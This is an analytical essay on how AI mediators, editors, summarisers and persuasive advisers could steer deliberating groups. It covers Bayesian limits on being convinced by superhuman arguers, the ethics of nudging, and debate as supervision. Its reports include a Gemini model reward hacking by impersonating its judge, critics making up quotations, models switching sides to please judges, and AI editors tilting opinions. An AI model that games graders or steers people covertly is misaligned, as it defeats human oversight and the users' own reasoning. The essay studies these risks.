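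This analysis was exploratory, because Parisi and colleagues had designed the study to measure agreement. Nine charities and two facilitators give 18 comparisons, of which about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The result for the Global Fund for Women had a p-value below 0.001, low enough to remain significant after a correction for 18 comparisons. But if the test counted each group member separately, it overstated the evidence, because three people who have just discussed a budget don't make independent choices. A new study should check whether the same charity loses out again.

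Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made sure that everyone was heard. Yet the facilitator did not balance how often members spoke, and groups wrote slightly fewer messages with one, 14 per round instead of 15. Parisi and colleagues conclude that people trusted the process more under the same conditions in which facilitators influenced the outcome. In ratings after each round, however, people felt about equally satisfied and heard with and without a facilitator.

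In the smaller study, which compared three models, participants liked Claude Haiku 4.5 least, and it also wrote the fewest words. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each wrote more than 500 words in a five-minute discussion, about five times as many as the three humans put together.

### Small edits that add up

An AI system can also influence a group by editing what its members write to each other. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested an assistant that suggested rewordings during divisive political conversations. The assistant improved the conversations without changing people's positions on policy. But a slant in such suggestions that is too small to matter in one conversation could still add up over many.

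Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, gave nine language models arguments and social media posts on 13 contested topics. They told the models to turn the arguments into posts or improve the existing posts, while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. They then used text classifiers to score each original and each edit from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

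All the models tilted posts in a consistent direction on some topics. When Google's Gemma 3 improved posts on six topics, it made them more favourable on every topic except atheism. The six included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so some of the tilt may reflect a habit of sounding positive rather than a political leaning. That habit could still affect the digital-minds panel, because a more positive answer to "Should the law protect them?" favours protection.

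A model's stated opinion does not reliably predict how its edits will tilt a post. The models expressed favourable views of atheism, for instance, but tended to make posts about it less favourable.

To work out what such edits might do to a group, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended a standard model of how opinions spread. In each round, a person's new view is a weighted average of her original view and the views that other people express. The AI edits every message before anyone else reads it, pulling it towards a "neutral point", the one opinion that the AI leaves unchanged. If a person's view is x, the neutral point is ν, and the AI keeps a share m of each message, other people read

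mx + (1 − m)ν.

Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an invisible neighbour who talks to everyone and never changes its mind.

Suppose every panel member starts at 0.5 on whether the law should protect digital minds. Each gives her original view a weight of 0.2 and other people's messages a weight of 0.8. The AI edits each message, giving the original a weight of 0.9 and a neutral point of 0.7 a weight of 0.1. One edit then moves a message from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52, a change few readers would notice.

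After one round, each member's view is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.52 = 0.516. In the next round, the AI edits messages that start from 0.516, so its new pull adds to the earlier one. Views rise to 0.528, then 0.536, and settle when another round would change nothing:

x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.07), which gives x = 0.156 / 0.28, or about 0.557.

The total shift is 0.057, nearly three times the 0.02 produced by a single edit. A panel that started out completely undecided now leans towards protection, although nobody has offered a new argument for it.

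The shift depends heavily on how attached people are to their original views. With the same AI and the same starting point, the group settles here:

| Weight on original view | Final view |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.518 |
| 0.2 | 0.557 |
| 0.05 | 0.631 |
| 0 | 0.700 |

People with no attachment to their original views end up at the AI's neutral point however weak its influence is, though they take longer to get there when it is weaker. This is a problem for the long reflection, which requires people to hold their present values loosely and keep talking for a very long time.

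Only the tilt in the edited posts comes from data. The model assumes that people keep averaging what they read and never discount a message because an AI has polished it. Real people might notice that posts have become unusually enthusiastic and discount them. The simulations used a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users but simulated the users' behavior. When 60% of them used AI editing, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the average effect of one edit.

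A panel could measure an AI editor's tilt before using it by having it edit messages from across the range of opinion and seeing which ones it leaves unchanged. In the simple version of the model, an editor whose neutral point matches the group's starting average doesn't move that average. The panel would need to repeat the measurement after every update, because an operator can change the tilt with one sentence of instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested X's "Explain this post" feature, in which Grok adds context to posts, on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's added claims supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, by an estimated 24 percentage points. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers removed an instruction that told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives".

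### Which opinions a summary leaves out

A public consultation may collect thousands of opinions, too many for participants to read, so its organisers may have an AI summarise them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models do this. For each of two questions, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions and asked respondents whether their view differed from that of most Americans. A separate model, trained on human ratings, then scored how well each summary represented each person, on a scale from 0 to 1.

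Every model's summaries represented people who saw themselves as a minority less well than other people. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariff policy and about 0.02 on how AI was changing people's lives. Randomly chosen groups of opinions showed almost no gap.

These differences are small, and the scoring model's scores matched human ratings only moderately. Some of the self-described minority were just unsure and had fairly common opinions. But the researchers also found gaps of 0.03 and 0.04 when they instead used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, which identified almost entirely different people.

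The Habermas Machine treated minorities better than this, probably because they could object. Its first statements weighted minority views only in proportion to their share of the group, and the extra weight came after the critiques. A system that goes straight from opinions to a summary gives no one a chance to object. Losing rare opinions could be especially harmful in moral deliberation. For example, a summary of public opinion on slavery in Aristotle's Athens might well have left out the people who opposed it.

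Some systems also write the opinions. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents interview users, remember their views and then deliberate for them. Opinions that the agents wrote from memory were more alike (average similarity 0.745, where 1 is the maximum) than those based on an interview about the topic (0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase.

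Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that when the agents had no information about a user's opinion, they used the language model's own view instead. A mediator that combined such opinions might report broad agreement among people who had never considered the question.

### Why agreement and satisfaction can't reveal steering

Researchers often judge a mediator by whether people agree more afterwards and whether they liked the process. Agreement measures how close people's views are, whatever those views are. If 32 of the 40 panel members end up on the same side about protecting digital minds, group agreement is 60 points whether they are for or against it. In the charity study, agreement barely changed while the allocation of money shifted.

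Satisfaction has a different weakness, because each member goes through the deliberation only once and never sees the conclusion another mediator would have led her to. She can tell whether the mediator mentioned her points and wrote clearly, but a mediator that steers the group toward a conclusion may do both very well.

When a task has a right answer, researchers can tell whether a mediator's influence helps. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups had to pick the correct candidate from several. With AI facilitation, 56.5% succeeded, compared with 32.6% of groups that decided on their own. Researchers can't score the digital-minds panel's recommendation this way, so if a mediator changed it, they couldn't tell whether the change was an improvement.

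Comparing similar groups that had different mediators would reveal steering, but it requires many people. If one mediator led 60% of groups to recommend protection and another led 40%, researchers would need about 97 groups per mediator to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. With panels of forty, they would need nearly 7,800 people, and a government that convenes a single panel can't detect the difference. With groups of five, they would need 970 people, about a sixth of the number who took part in the Habermas Machine experiments.

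## Whether being persuaded by a superhuman arguer is evidence

Suppose a panel member starts out opposed to protecting digital minds. Her adviser writes her a three-page argument for protection. She reads it twice, finds no mistake, and changes her mind. Then she learns that the same adviser wrote three pages against protection for a member who favoured it, and that he couldn't find a mistake either. She now has less reason to trust her change of mind, even though the argument that caused it is the same.

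### How much being convinced counts for

Being convinced supports a claim only as far as it is more probable when the claim is true. An ordinary arguer might convince her of a true claim 60% of the time and of a false one 20% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 3. A superhuman arguer might manage 98% and 95%, a ratio of about 1.03. If she starts at 50%, these invented figures imply that her confidence should change as follows:

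| Arguer | After it convinces her | After it fails to |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75% | 33% |
| Superhuman | 51% | 29% |

The superhuman arguer's success tells her almost nothing. Its failure would tell her more, but it hardly ever fails.

An adviser could reach this point without any new kind of rhetoric. Suppose the ordinary arguer writes 12 independent drafts and can predict which will convince her. At least one draft will convince her 93% of the time if the claim is false and almost always if it is true, so the ratio of the true-claim rate to the false-claim rate falls from 3 to 1.07. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' most successful persuasion training worked in much the same way. Real drafts resemble one another and predictions are imperfect, so the ratio would fall more slowly in practice. It would still fall, because true claims already succeed more often and have less room to improve,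 so most of the gain goes to false ones.

There is some evidence that AI has already narrowed the gap. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared AI models with people who were paid to persuade. Some models were better than the paid humans at leading people to correct answers, but DeepSeek v3 was not. The AI's advantage was more consistent in leading people to wrong answers.

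In Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments, participants rated the arguments of GPT-4o without safeguards as stronger when it promoted a conspiracy theory (4.11 out of 5) than when it debunked one (3.84). Nearly all the theories were false, so in that setting, how strong an argument seemed was a slightly misleading guide to whether its conclusion was true.

The mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards did favour the truth, in that only arguing against a theory had much effect on them. A panel member's willingness to put her name to a conclusion may be a better sign that it is true than her feeling convinced.

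### What the adviser's choice of side adds

These ratios assume that someone else tells the adviser which side to argue. Suppose instead that it argues only for what it believes, and that it is right 90% of the time. It then argues for protection nine times as often when protection is right as when it is wrong. Learning which side it took has a likelihood ratio of 9, so that alone should raise her confidence from 50% to 90%. Reading the argument and finding it convincing adds another 0.3 percentage points.

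Nearly all the weight now rests on the adviser's honesty and competence, and a little doubt about either removes much of it. An adviser that is right only 60% of the time has a ratio of 1.5. Or suppose it is right 90% of the time, but a company may have ordered it to argue for protection whatever it believes:

| Chance that it is following such an order | Likelihood ratio when it argues for protection | Her confidence, starting from 50% |
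|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 90% |
| 10% | 4.8 | 83% |
| 20% | 3.3 | 77% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 63% |

If the adviser argued against protection, the ratio would be 9 to 1 against it in every row, because an adviser under that order would never do so.

People can learn how reliable an adviser is, but apparently only if they find out the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed questions about subjects such as physics and probability with a chatbot. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow a consistently correct chatbot 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, with no reliable difference between them.

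A chatbot with a good record could still persuade people of a falsehood. In the first experiment, which gave feedback, a chatbot that had been right four times in a row shifted participants' confidence by about 46 points when its fifth claim was false, compared with 45 points overall. Only 24 people heard a false claim after four true ones, but nothing suggests that they noticed it was false. The digital-minds panel would have to judge its adviser's moral competence without any feedback.

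### Clever arguers and filtered evidence

In *The Bottom Line*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, describes an arguer whose honesty can't be relied on. One of two sealed boxes contains a diamond. The boxes' owners bid for the services of a clever arguer, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes "Box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page, then fills the space above with true signs that favour box B. The conclusion depends only on who paid more, whatever the arguer writes above it. A curious inquirer lists the signs on both boxes before working out a conclusion, so different signs would have led to a different conclusion.

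The arguer's individual facts are still true, and *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) considers what a listener should infer from them. A coin is equally likely to be biased two to one towards heads or two to one towards tails. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips, the probability that the coin favours heads is 89%. If the speaker picks three heads to report and never mentions tails, the probability is 59%. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 6%. So the listener has to consider how likely this speaker was to make this report, as well as whether it is true. Grossman's apple buyers reason the same way about a silent seller.

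In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky adds that a listener's confidence should rise while a clever arguer keeps producing points, and drop sharply when the arguer stops, because the listener learns only then that there are no more. Suppose that at each stage the arguer has an 80% chance of having another point if the conclusion is true, and a 60% chance if it is false. Five points should raise the listener's confidence from 50% to 81%, and stopping there should lower it to 68%. If a superhuman arguer's chances are 99% and 98%, five points should raise the listener's confidence only from 50% to 51%. If an adviser always has another point, whether or not the conclusion is true, the listener learns nothing from hearing it continue.

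The blogger dkl9 (2023) replies in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that convincing arguments for false claims are hard to make. A clever arguer with ordinary resources will often fail to make one, so success is some evidence for the claim even if the arguer chose the conclusion in advance. This is right, and it is why the ordinary arguer in the first example had a ratio of 3. But the reply depends on the arguer's ability being limited. At a ratio of 1.03, a listener would need about 35 independent arguments to match one from the ordinary arguer, and arguments from a single adviser aren't independent.

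Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument as filtered. People who already know their own side's best arguments have no reason to assume there are more, so a new fact on the other side should still move them. If the adviser points out that someone could copy a digital mind a million times overnight, a panel member can check this, and it matters whatever the adviser's motive is. She should be much more wary of the impression that the facts together settle the question.

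### Refusing to be convinced

Some people respond to skilled arguers by refusing to change their minds. Scott Alexander's blog post *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019) defends this for most people most of the time. When Alexander read pseudohistory as a young person, Immanuel Velikovsky's theories about the ancient world seemed obviously correct, then so did the rebuttals, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Other cranks were nearly as convincing, though their theories contradicted one another. Alexander concluded that feeling convinced was no guide to the truth in ancient history, and decided to go on believing the professors. If false arguments sound as good as true ones, the correct Bayesian response is to ignore how good they sound.

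A panel member could test herself in a similar way by asking the adviser for the best case for each of three incompatible conclusions. If all three convince her, she has learned not to rely on feeling convinced. If only one does, she has learned less, because the adviser may not have tried equally hard on all three.

Alexander admits that this kind of stubbornness has a downside. People who act on arguments are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but only they can discover that something everybody believes is wrong. An Athenian who refused to accept strange conclusions would have resisted sophists, but would also have rejected a good argument against slavery. Stubbornness can also protect people from mistakes that are respectable at the time. A law student commenting on *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* points out that Pierce Butler was the only justice to dissent in *Buck v. Bell*,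 the 1927 sterilisation case, and that he gave no reasons, while the other side had very convincing ones. The student allows that Butler may just have been lucky.

Alexander could also fall back on professors who had spent decades on the subject. There is no comparable settled expertise on digital minds, and superhuman arguers could make experts less reliable too. Suppose good arguments convince an expert of 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones, a ratio of 8. If half the arguments she reads now come from a superhuman arguer, and she can't tell which, the ratio falls to 1.7. She would then be right to change her mind less often, even when a human colleague had found something important. Progress in her field would slow, because it depends on experts taking strange new ideas seriously.

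One answer is that an AI this persuasive would know more than the experts, so it would no longer matter whether they learned from arguments. That may be true in chemistry, where experiments can show who is right. But in ethics, human experts would be among the few people in a position to question whether the AI knew more, and they would have lost much of their ability to do so.

### The dogmatism paradox

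Saul Kripke presented a paradox in a 1972 lecture in which knowing something seems to entitle a person to ignore any argument or evidence against it. If she knows that a claim is true, she knows that any evidence against it is misleading, and it seems reasonable to disregard misleading evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives the example of a driver who knows where his car is parked. When a reliable colleague reports seeing a car just like it towed away, he calls the report misleading, and he says the same about a phone call from the towing company.

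Gilbert Harman's solution is that new evidence can destroy knowledge. The driver knew where the car was until the colleague spoke. After that he no longer knows where it is, so he can't use that knowledge to dismiss the report.

Suppose a panel member knows that slavery is wrong, and a superhuman adviser is about to give her a brilliant argument that it is permissible. She is in a better position than the driver, because a reliable colleague seldom reports a towing that didn't happen, while this adviser could produce a brilliant argument whether or not slavery was permissible. Hearing the argument should therefore hardly reduce her confidence. She can set it aside because of what she knows about its source, not just because she disagrees with its conclusion. The encyclopedia describes an auditor who expects a biased list of facts and ignores it on similar grounds.

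Kripke pointed out that a quick-thinking dogmatist could avoid evidence against their view. Bob Beddor objects that planning to do this is irrational. He builds on I. J. Good's proof that gathering evidence is the best policy when it takes almost no effort or money. But Good's proof assumes that people respond to evidence correctly. Suppose someone is rightly 95% sure of a claim but can't help believing whatever convinces her. If she listens to a superhuman arguer for the other side, she will give up the claim about 95% of the time, and in roughly 19 out of 20 of those cases the claim was true. So someone who can't discount an argument after hearing it may reasonably decline to hear it.

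This policy protects errors as well as knowledge. John Biro (2022), in *“Dogmatism” and Dogmatism*, argues that people's attitude to evidence depends on what they think they know, and Aristotle presumably thought he knew that slavery was acceptable. Rachel Fraser describes a further danger, that people use a belief to discard contrary data and then become more confident because the remaining data agree. Robert Millikan left some measurements out of his Nobel Prize-winning work on the electron's charge, perhaps with good reason. A panel that discarded every argument against its view as manipulation would learn nothing from the agreement among the remaining arguments.

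### Valid arguments from accepted premises

A natural objection is that logic doesn't depend on who is speaking. If a panel member accepts the premises of an argument and the conclusion follows from them, she seems bound to accept the conclusion, however clever the adviser is. Alexander's essay was a response to a friend who thought that people lack the basic skill of accepting such conclusions. The objection is partly right, because the adviser's talent doesn't invalidate a step that she has checked and found valid.

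But a valid argument shows only that she can't consistently accept the premises and reject the conclusion. She can still give up a premise, as people do with the three trolley claims. She also has more reason to doubt a premise if the adviser chose it. Suppose she accepts 1,000 claims, of which 980 are true. Three picked at random have a 94% chance of all being true. But every valid argument for a false conclusion needs at least one false premise, so an adviser trying to convince her of something false will look for a premise among the 20 false claims, because she already accepts them.

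Alexander mentions several arguments that people treat this way, including the simulation argument, which suggests that we may be living in a computer simulation. Alexander has never heard a coherent argument against any of them or met anyone who fully lives by their conclusions.

Mathematics has a better safeguard in the proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Suppose an adviser can find proofs for 30% of true conjectures, and the checker mistakenly accepts a proof of a false one once in a million attempts. The likelihood ratio of an accepted proof is then 300,000. If the adviser improves and can prove 90% of true conjectures, the ratio rises to 900,000, as long as the adviser doesn't also get better at finding bugs in the checker. Greater skill at arguing makes persuading a human judge less informative, but it doesn't weaken the evidence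 from passing a sound checker.

A proof checker would also accept a moral argument such as "The law should protect anything that can suffer; some digital systems can suffer; therefore the law should protect them." But the panel disagrees about the two premises and about how much suffering matters compared with legal confusion, not about whether the conclusion follows. Formal proofs can still help, as when List and Pettit proved that no voting rule satisfies all their conditions, but such a proof doesn't establish which condition to give up.

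Mathematicians sometimes disagree about premises too. According to the encyclopedia, L. E. J. Brouwer doubted the law of excluded middle (that every statement is either true or false) and persuaded a minority of mathematicians to avoid proofs that depend on it. But mathematicians can identify exactly which proofs use a disputed rule, whereas a moral argument may depend on a disputed judgment that neither the adviser nor the listener has stated.

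### Why training may favour persuasion over truth

Wei Dai's worry that AI systems might game the judgment of human graders applies to training. If developers train an AI on the grades philosophers give its arguments, training favours a convincing argument over a correct one whenever the two differ, even if everyone involved wants the truth.

A developer might try to correct this by penalising the AI whenever it wins approval for an answer that is provably wrong. This requires questions with known answers, so the AI would have to generalise from subjects like mathematics to ethics, and it might instead learn to be honest only where someone can check its answers.

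In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style math problems and rewarded it when a weaker model judged its answer correct. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the trained model's answers contained comments that impersonated the judge. The judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The researchers could measure the decline in accuracy because they had the correct answers, but philosophers grading moral arguments would see only that their approval was rising.

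Kenton and colleagues then added a critic and rewarded it for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and didn't collapse afterwards. The peak was 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

However, the critic also learned to persuade. It attacked correct solutions even when it was instructed to confirm them. Without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length, and when the judge was weaker, it made up quotations. In a separate test, a critic could learn to recognise correct solutions but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth.

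### Whether truth wins debates

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using debate to supervise AI. Two AI systems argue opposite sides, and a less capable judge decides between them. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a panel that can't evaluate one superhuman adviser might still learn something from two that disagree.

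Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise the mixed results of early debate experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text. In 2023 and 2024, debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. When nobody had hidden information, it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps a weak judge only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

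Carro and colleagues' own experiments tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Those who questioned a single AI, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement after debate was statistically significant. But each condition had only about 100 people, and the debate group happened to start lower, so the nine-point difference between the final scores could be due to chance.

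If the 57.6% accuracy holds for both true and false claims, a verdict after a debate has a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, a ratio of 1.9. People who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, a ratio of 3, the same as for being convinced by the ordinary arguer in the first example. A panel would therefore do better to count confident votes after a debate than to rely on one member's impression.

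AI judges benefited less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. When three copies of one model discussed their verdicts, a copy that was the only one to be right gave in 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a copy that was the only one to be wrong. In panels of different models, the lone correct model gave in less often than the lone incorrect one. This is a reason to use several different models if people hand some of the judging in a long reflection to AI systems, although the difference in three-member panels could be due to chance.

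These tests all had answer keys, but the same research group had earlier tried debate on questions without them, most of which were moral dilemmas. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, established which side each of four models favoured on 145 questions, then had the models debate before an AI judge. The models won more often when they defended their own views, but this may be because the judge already agreed with them, since it chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whoever defended it. The result would be encouraging if the models' views were usually right and the judge had recognised better arguments. However, when another AI compared individual arguments without knowing what the models believed, it preferred those they had written against their own views.

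When the researchers let the models choose a side and described a judge who would disagree with them, the models often switched to the judge's side. If an adviser chooses sides this way, its choice shows what its listener already thinks but is no evidence of what is right. A panel member who treated the choice as honest would give it a likelihood ratio of 9 when the correct ratio was 1.

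## Whether any advice can be free of influence

A panel member who has learned how advisers steer people might ask for one that doesn't influence her at all. Suppose a company runs two identical copies of a digital mind and wants to delete one, and she asks her adviser whether this would kill anyone. The adviser could point out that the deleted copy's experiences would stop, and that its memories and values would continue in the other copy. Both points are true and relevant. But the adviser knows from years of talking with her that she will conclude deletion is killing if she hears about the experiences first, and that it isn't if she hears about the memories first.

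### The argument that influence is unavoidable

Her adviser's situation suggests a general argument:

1. Any finite answer leaves things out, uses particular words and puts its points in some order.
2. For some people, these choices change the conclusion.
3. A capable adviser can predict how.
4. So whatever it says, it knowingly favours an outcome.

An adviser probably can't answer a question without choosing what to include, how to word it and what to put first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who has to describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate. A doctor who gives both still has to give one first.

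Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side. If 24 of the 40 panel members already think deletion is harmless, an adviser that refuses to discuss the question makes them more likely to win the vote. A position halfway between two camps isn't neutral either, because it's a third position with its own supporters and opponents.

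The experiments on framing and order show that such choices change some people's conclusions. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) describes a study in which researchers asked people how much they would pay to reduce their yearly risk of dying in a road accident by 4 in 100,000. The researchers started with £25 for some people and £75 for others, then moved the figure up and down to find the least and the most each person might pay. People who started from £25 would pay at most £149, while those who started from £75 would pay at least £232.

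Sunstein and Thaler also discuss how much the lives of future people count, a question that would matter in a long reflection. One set of surveys suggested that people value saving one life today as much as saving 45 lives in 100 years. But when researchers asked people to compare a single death from pollution next year with one in 100 years, most called them equally bad.

The argument applies to unsettled questions, on which people often want advice. It doesn't show that all advice steers people, because firm moral beliefs are more stable.

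The claim about prediction has less support. In the political experiments, personal information about users made AI models only slightly more persuasive, so current models may be poor at predicting how one person will react. But an adviser can favour an outcome without much information about individuals, by presenting the points in an order that leads more people to that conclusion. A company with millions of users could easily measure which order does this.

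A developer could prevent the adviser from predicting how its answers would affect people's conclusions. The adviser would then no longer knowingly favour an outcome, but its answers would still influence what people concluded, and it could not notice if those answers always leaned the same way.

### Foreseeing an effect without aiming at it

The word "favours" in the argument's conclusion could mean that the adviser intends the member to reach a particular view, or only that it foresees the member will. A dentist knows that drilling will hurt but doesn't drill in order to cause pain. Similarly, the adviser might mention the copy's experiences first only because they are easier to understand, even though it foresees that the member will conclude that deletion is killing.

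One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the adviser would still have begun with the experiences if it had expected the opposite effect. If so, her likely conclusion played no part in its choice. Otherwise, it was aiming at a conclusion.

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch see an important difference between trying to convince someone with facts and valid arguments and trying to exploit her inattention. In passages reproduced in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018), they concede that people may accept an argument because of the speaker's smile or air of authority, but they argue that the difference would remain even if persuasion always worked partly in this way. Robert Noggle's account of manipulation also depends on aims. As *Interpersonal Manipulation* summarises it, a manipulator tries to get someone to violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms of belief, desire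 or emotion. An adviser that begins with the clearer point isn't trying to do that, so it isn't manipulating anyone on Noggle's account.

The objection therefore succeeds against the argument as stated, but it leaves a weaker conclusion, that on unsettled questions an adviser will often foreseeably make one outcome more likely. Doing so is less blameworthy than aiming at that outcome, but the effect on the deliberation is the same. If 100 million people asked an adviser about deleting copies, and its usual order of presentation determined the answer for 2% of them, the adviser would decide two million people's views without intending to.

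The distinction also doesn't help the adviser when the two orders are equally clear. Then the adviser's only reason to prefer one is the effect it foresees.

### The dispute over nudging

Economists and philosophers have had a similar argument about nudges, ways of presenting options that influence choices without removing any. Sunstein and Thaler imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever food comes early in the line. She could arrange the food to make customers as well off as possible, arrange it at random, try to make them obese, or try to give them what they would choose on their own.

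Sunstein and Thaler doubt that anyone would defend arranging the cafeteria's food at random or in a way that promotes obesity. Giving customers what they would choose on their own is often impossible, however respectful it sounds, because their choices depend on the arrangement. Since the director cannot avoid influencing them, Sunstein and Thaler conclude that she should do it for their benefit. They cite employers who automatically enrolled workers in a retirement plan and let them opt out. In one study, initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86%.

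This reasoning works less well for moral advice. Most workers would probably agree that they should save something for retirement, but the panel does not agree about deleting copies. An adviser that arranged its points to lead the panel to the best conclusion would first have to decide what that conclusion was, which is the panel's job. A random arrangement is much easier to defend when nobody knows which option is best.

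Hausman and Welch accept that influence must be permissible when it is unavoidable. But they think deliberately shaping someone's choice imposes one person's will on another, even if chance would have influenced the choice just as much.

They also suggest that hidden influence can be worse than open force. A driver who wears a seat belt because the law requires it still makes up her own mind about seat belts. Subliminal television messages that made people brush their teeth would interfere with viewers' control over their own judgments. By this reasoning, a government that openly forbade the panel to recommend protection would not interfere with members' opinions, but a secretly slanted adviser would change what they wanted to vote for, even though they remained free to vote.

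An adviser might try to avoid responsibility by asking the panel member which point she wants to hear first. Hausman and Welch include required choices among the measures that can counteract people's weaknesses without pushing them towards either option. But Sunstein and Thaler argue that some people would rather not choose, and that requiring a choice has effects of its own. When employers made workers decide about the retirement plan, more enrolled than when they had to opt in, but fewer than when enrolment was automatic. The panel member also has little basis for choosing, since she doesn't know how either point will affect her. The adviser also has to describe both points to offer her the choice.

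### Why advice has to change some conclusions

Under the strictest ideal, advice would never change a conclusion, so it could not correct a wrong one. Suppose a panel member answers 100 questions that have right answers, and would get 70 right on her own. If advice never changes her answers, she will still get 70 right. To raise her score to 80, an adviser has to change at least ten of her answers.

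Such advice might still help her understand why her answers are right. But an explanation that improves her understanding may also show her a mistake, so to keep its promise, the adviser would have to withhold any explanation that might reveal one. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt warn that rewarding AI models for leaving users' views unchanged could lead the models to stop people from changing their minds even when those people want to.

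A reasonable ideal therefore has to allow teaching while limiting steering. Philosophers and designers have suggested several ways to distinguish the two. The question about the two copies is a good test of these proposals because both orders seem fair.

### Influence only through reasons

An adviser that influenced people only through reasons would avoid flattery, a frightening tone and subliminal messages, but it could still steer them by choosing the order in which it gave those reasons. In the example, the loss of a copy's experiences and the survival of its memories both bear on whether deletion is killing. The member is therefore responding to reasons whichever she hears first, even though the adviser could use the order to lead her to either conclusion.

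Giving reasons can also be disrespectful. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when the speaker does so out of distrust of her judgment, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a matter that is hers to decide. An adviser that kept returning to the copy's experiences because it doubted she had taken them seriously might fit this description, even if every reason it gave was good.

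### No direction chosen by the adviser

A second rule would forbid the adviser to let the expected conclusion affect what it says. It could still begin with the experiences because they are easier to understand, but not to lead her to oppose deletion. This would rule out deliberate steering, even for her own good.

Fisher and colleagues note that nobody can fully discern a decision-maker's intentions, which makes neutrality of intent hard to verify. Researchers could at least test an AI system by telling it that a listener would react one way, then that the same listener would react the opposite way, and seeing whether its answer changed. But the system might behave differently if it recognised the test.

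An adviser can also follow this rule and still have a consistent slant. If it learned in training that explanations usually start with experiences, it will start there with everyone, and more people will conclude that deletion is killing. Once it notices the slant, it can't correct it without considering which conclusion its answers favour, which the rule forbids. Its developers could correct it instead, but they would then be choosing which way its answers lean.

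### The same conclusion under every fair presentation

The adviser could instead aim for conclusions that a person would reach under every fair presentation. If she would call deletion killing regardless of the order of the points or which fair wording was used, the adviser's choice of presentation hasn't steered her. Checking every presentation is impractical, because five points can come in 120 orders, and two fair wordings for each point bring the total to 3,840. But trying a few very different ones would often reveal that a conclusion depends on the presentation.

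In the case of the two copies, no conclusion passes the test. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, makes a related criticism of Thaler and Sunstein, who judge nudges by the "purified" preferences a person would have without flaws in her reasoning. Behavioural economists have found that people don't have a stable ranking of their options, so there may be no purified ranking to judge nudges by. Similarly, a person's reflection may have more than one moral view as a stable end point.

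The test is still useful as a warning. The adviser could tell the member that her answer depends on which point she hears first, and she might decide she doesn't have a settled view. This influences her too, but towards an accurate opinion of how firm her judgment is. The adviser would also have to decide which presentations count as fair. If it counted only those that began with the copy's experiences, the member's conclusion would look stable.

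### Influence a person would endorse if she knew about it

Another test is whether the member would accept the influence if the adviser explained it. The adviser might say, "I'll start with the copy's experiences because they are easier to understand, but people who hear about them first more often conclude that deletion is killing." This test would rule out many tricks. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Alan Strudler's view that a method is manipulative if it changes someone's behaviour only because she is unaware of how it works. She would be unlikely to accept such a method, and explaining it to her would usually stop it from working.

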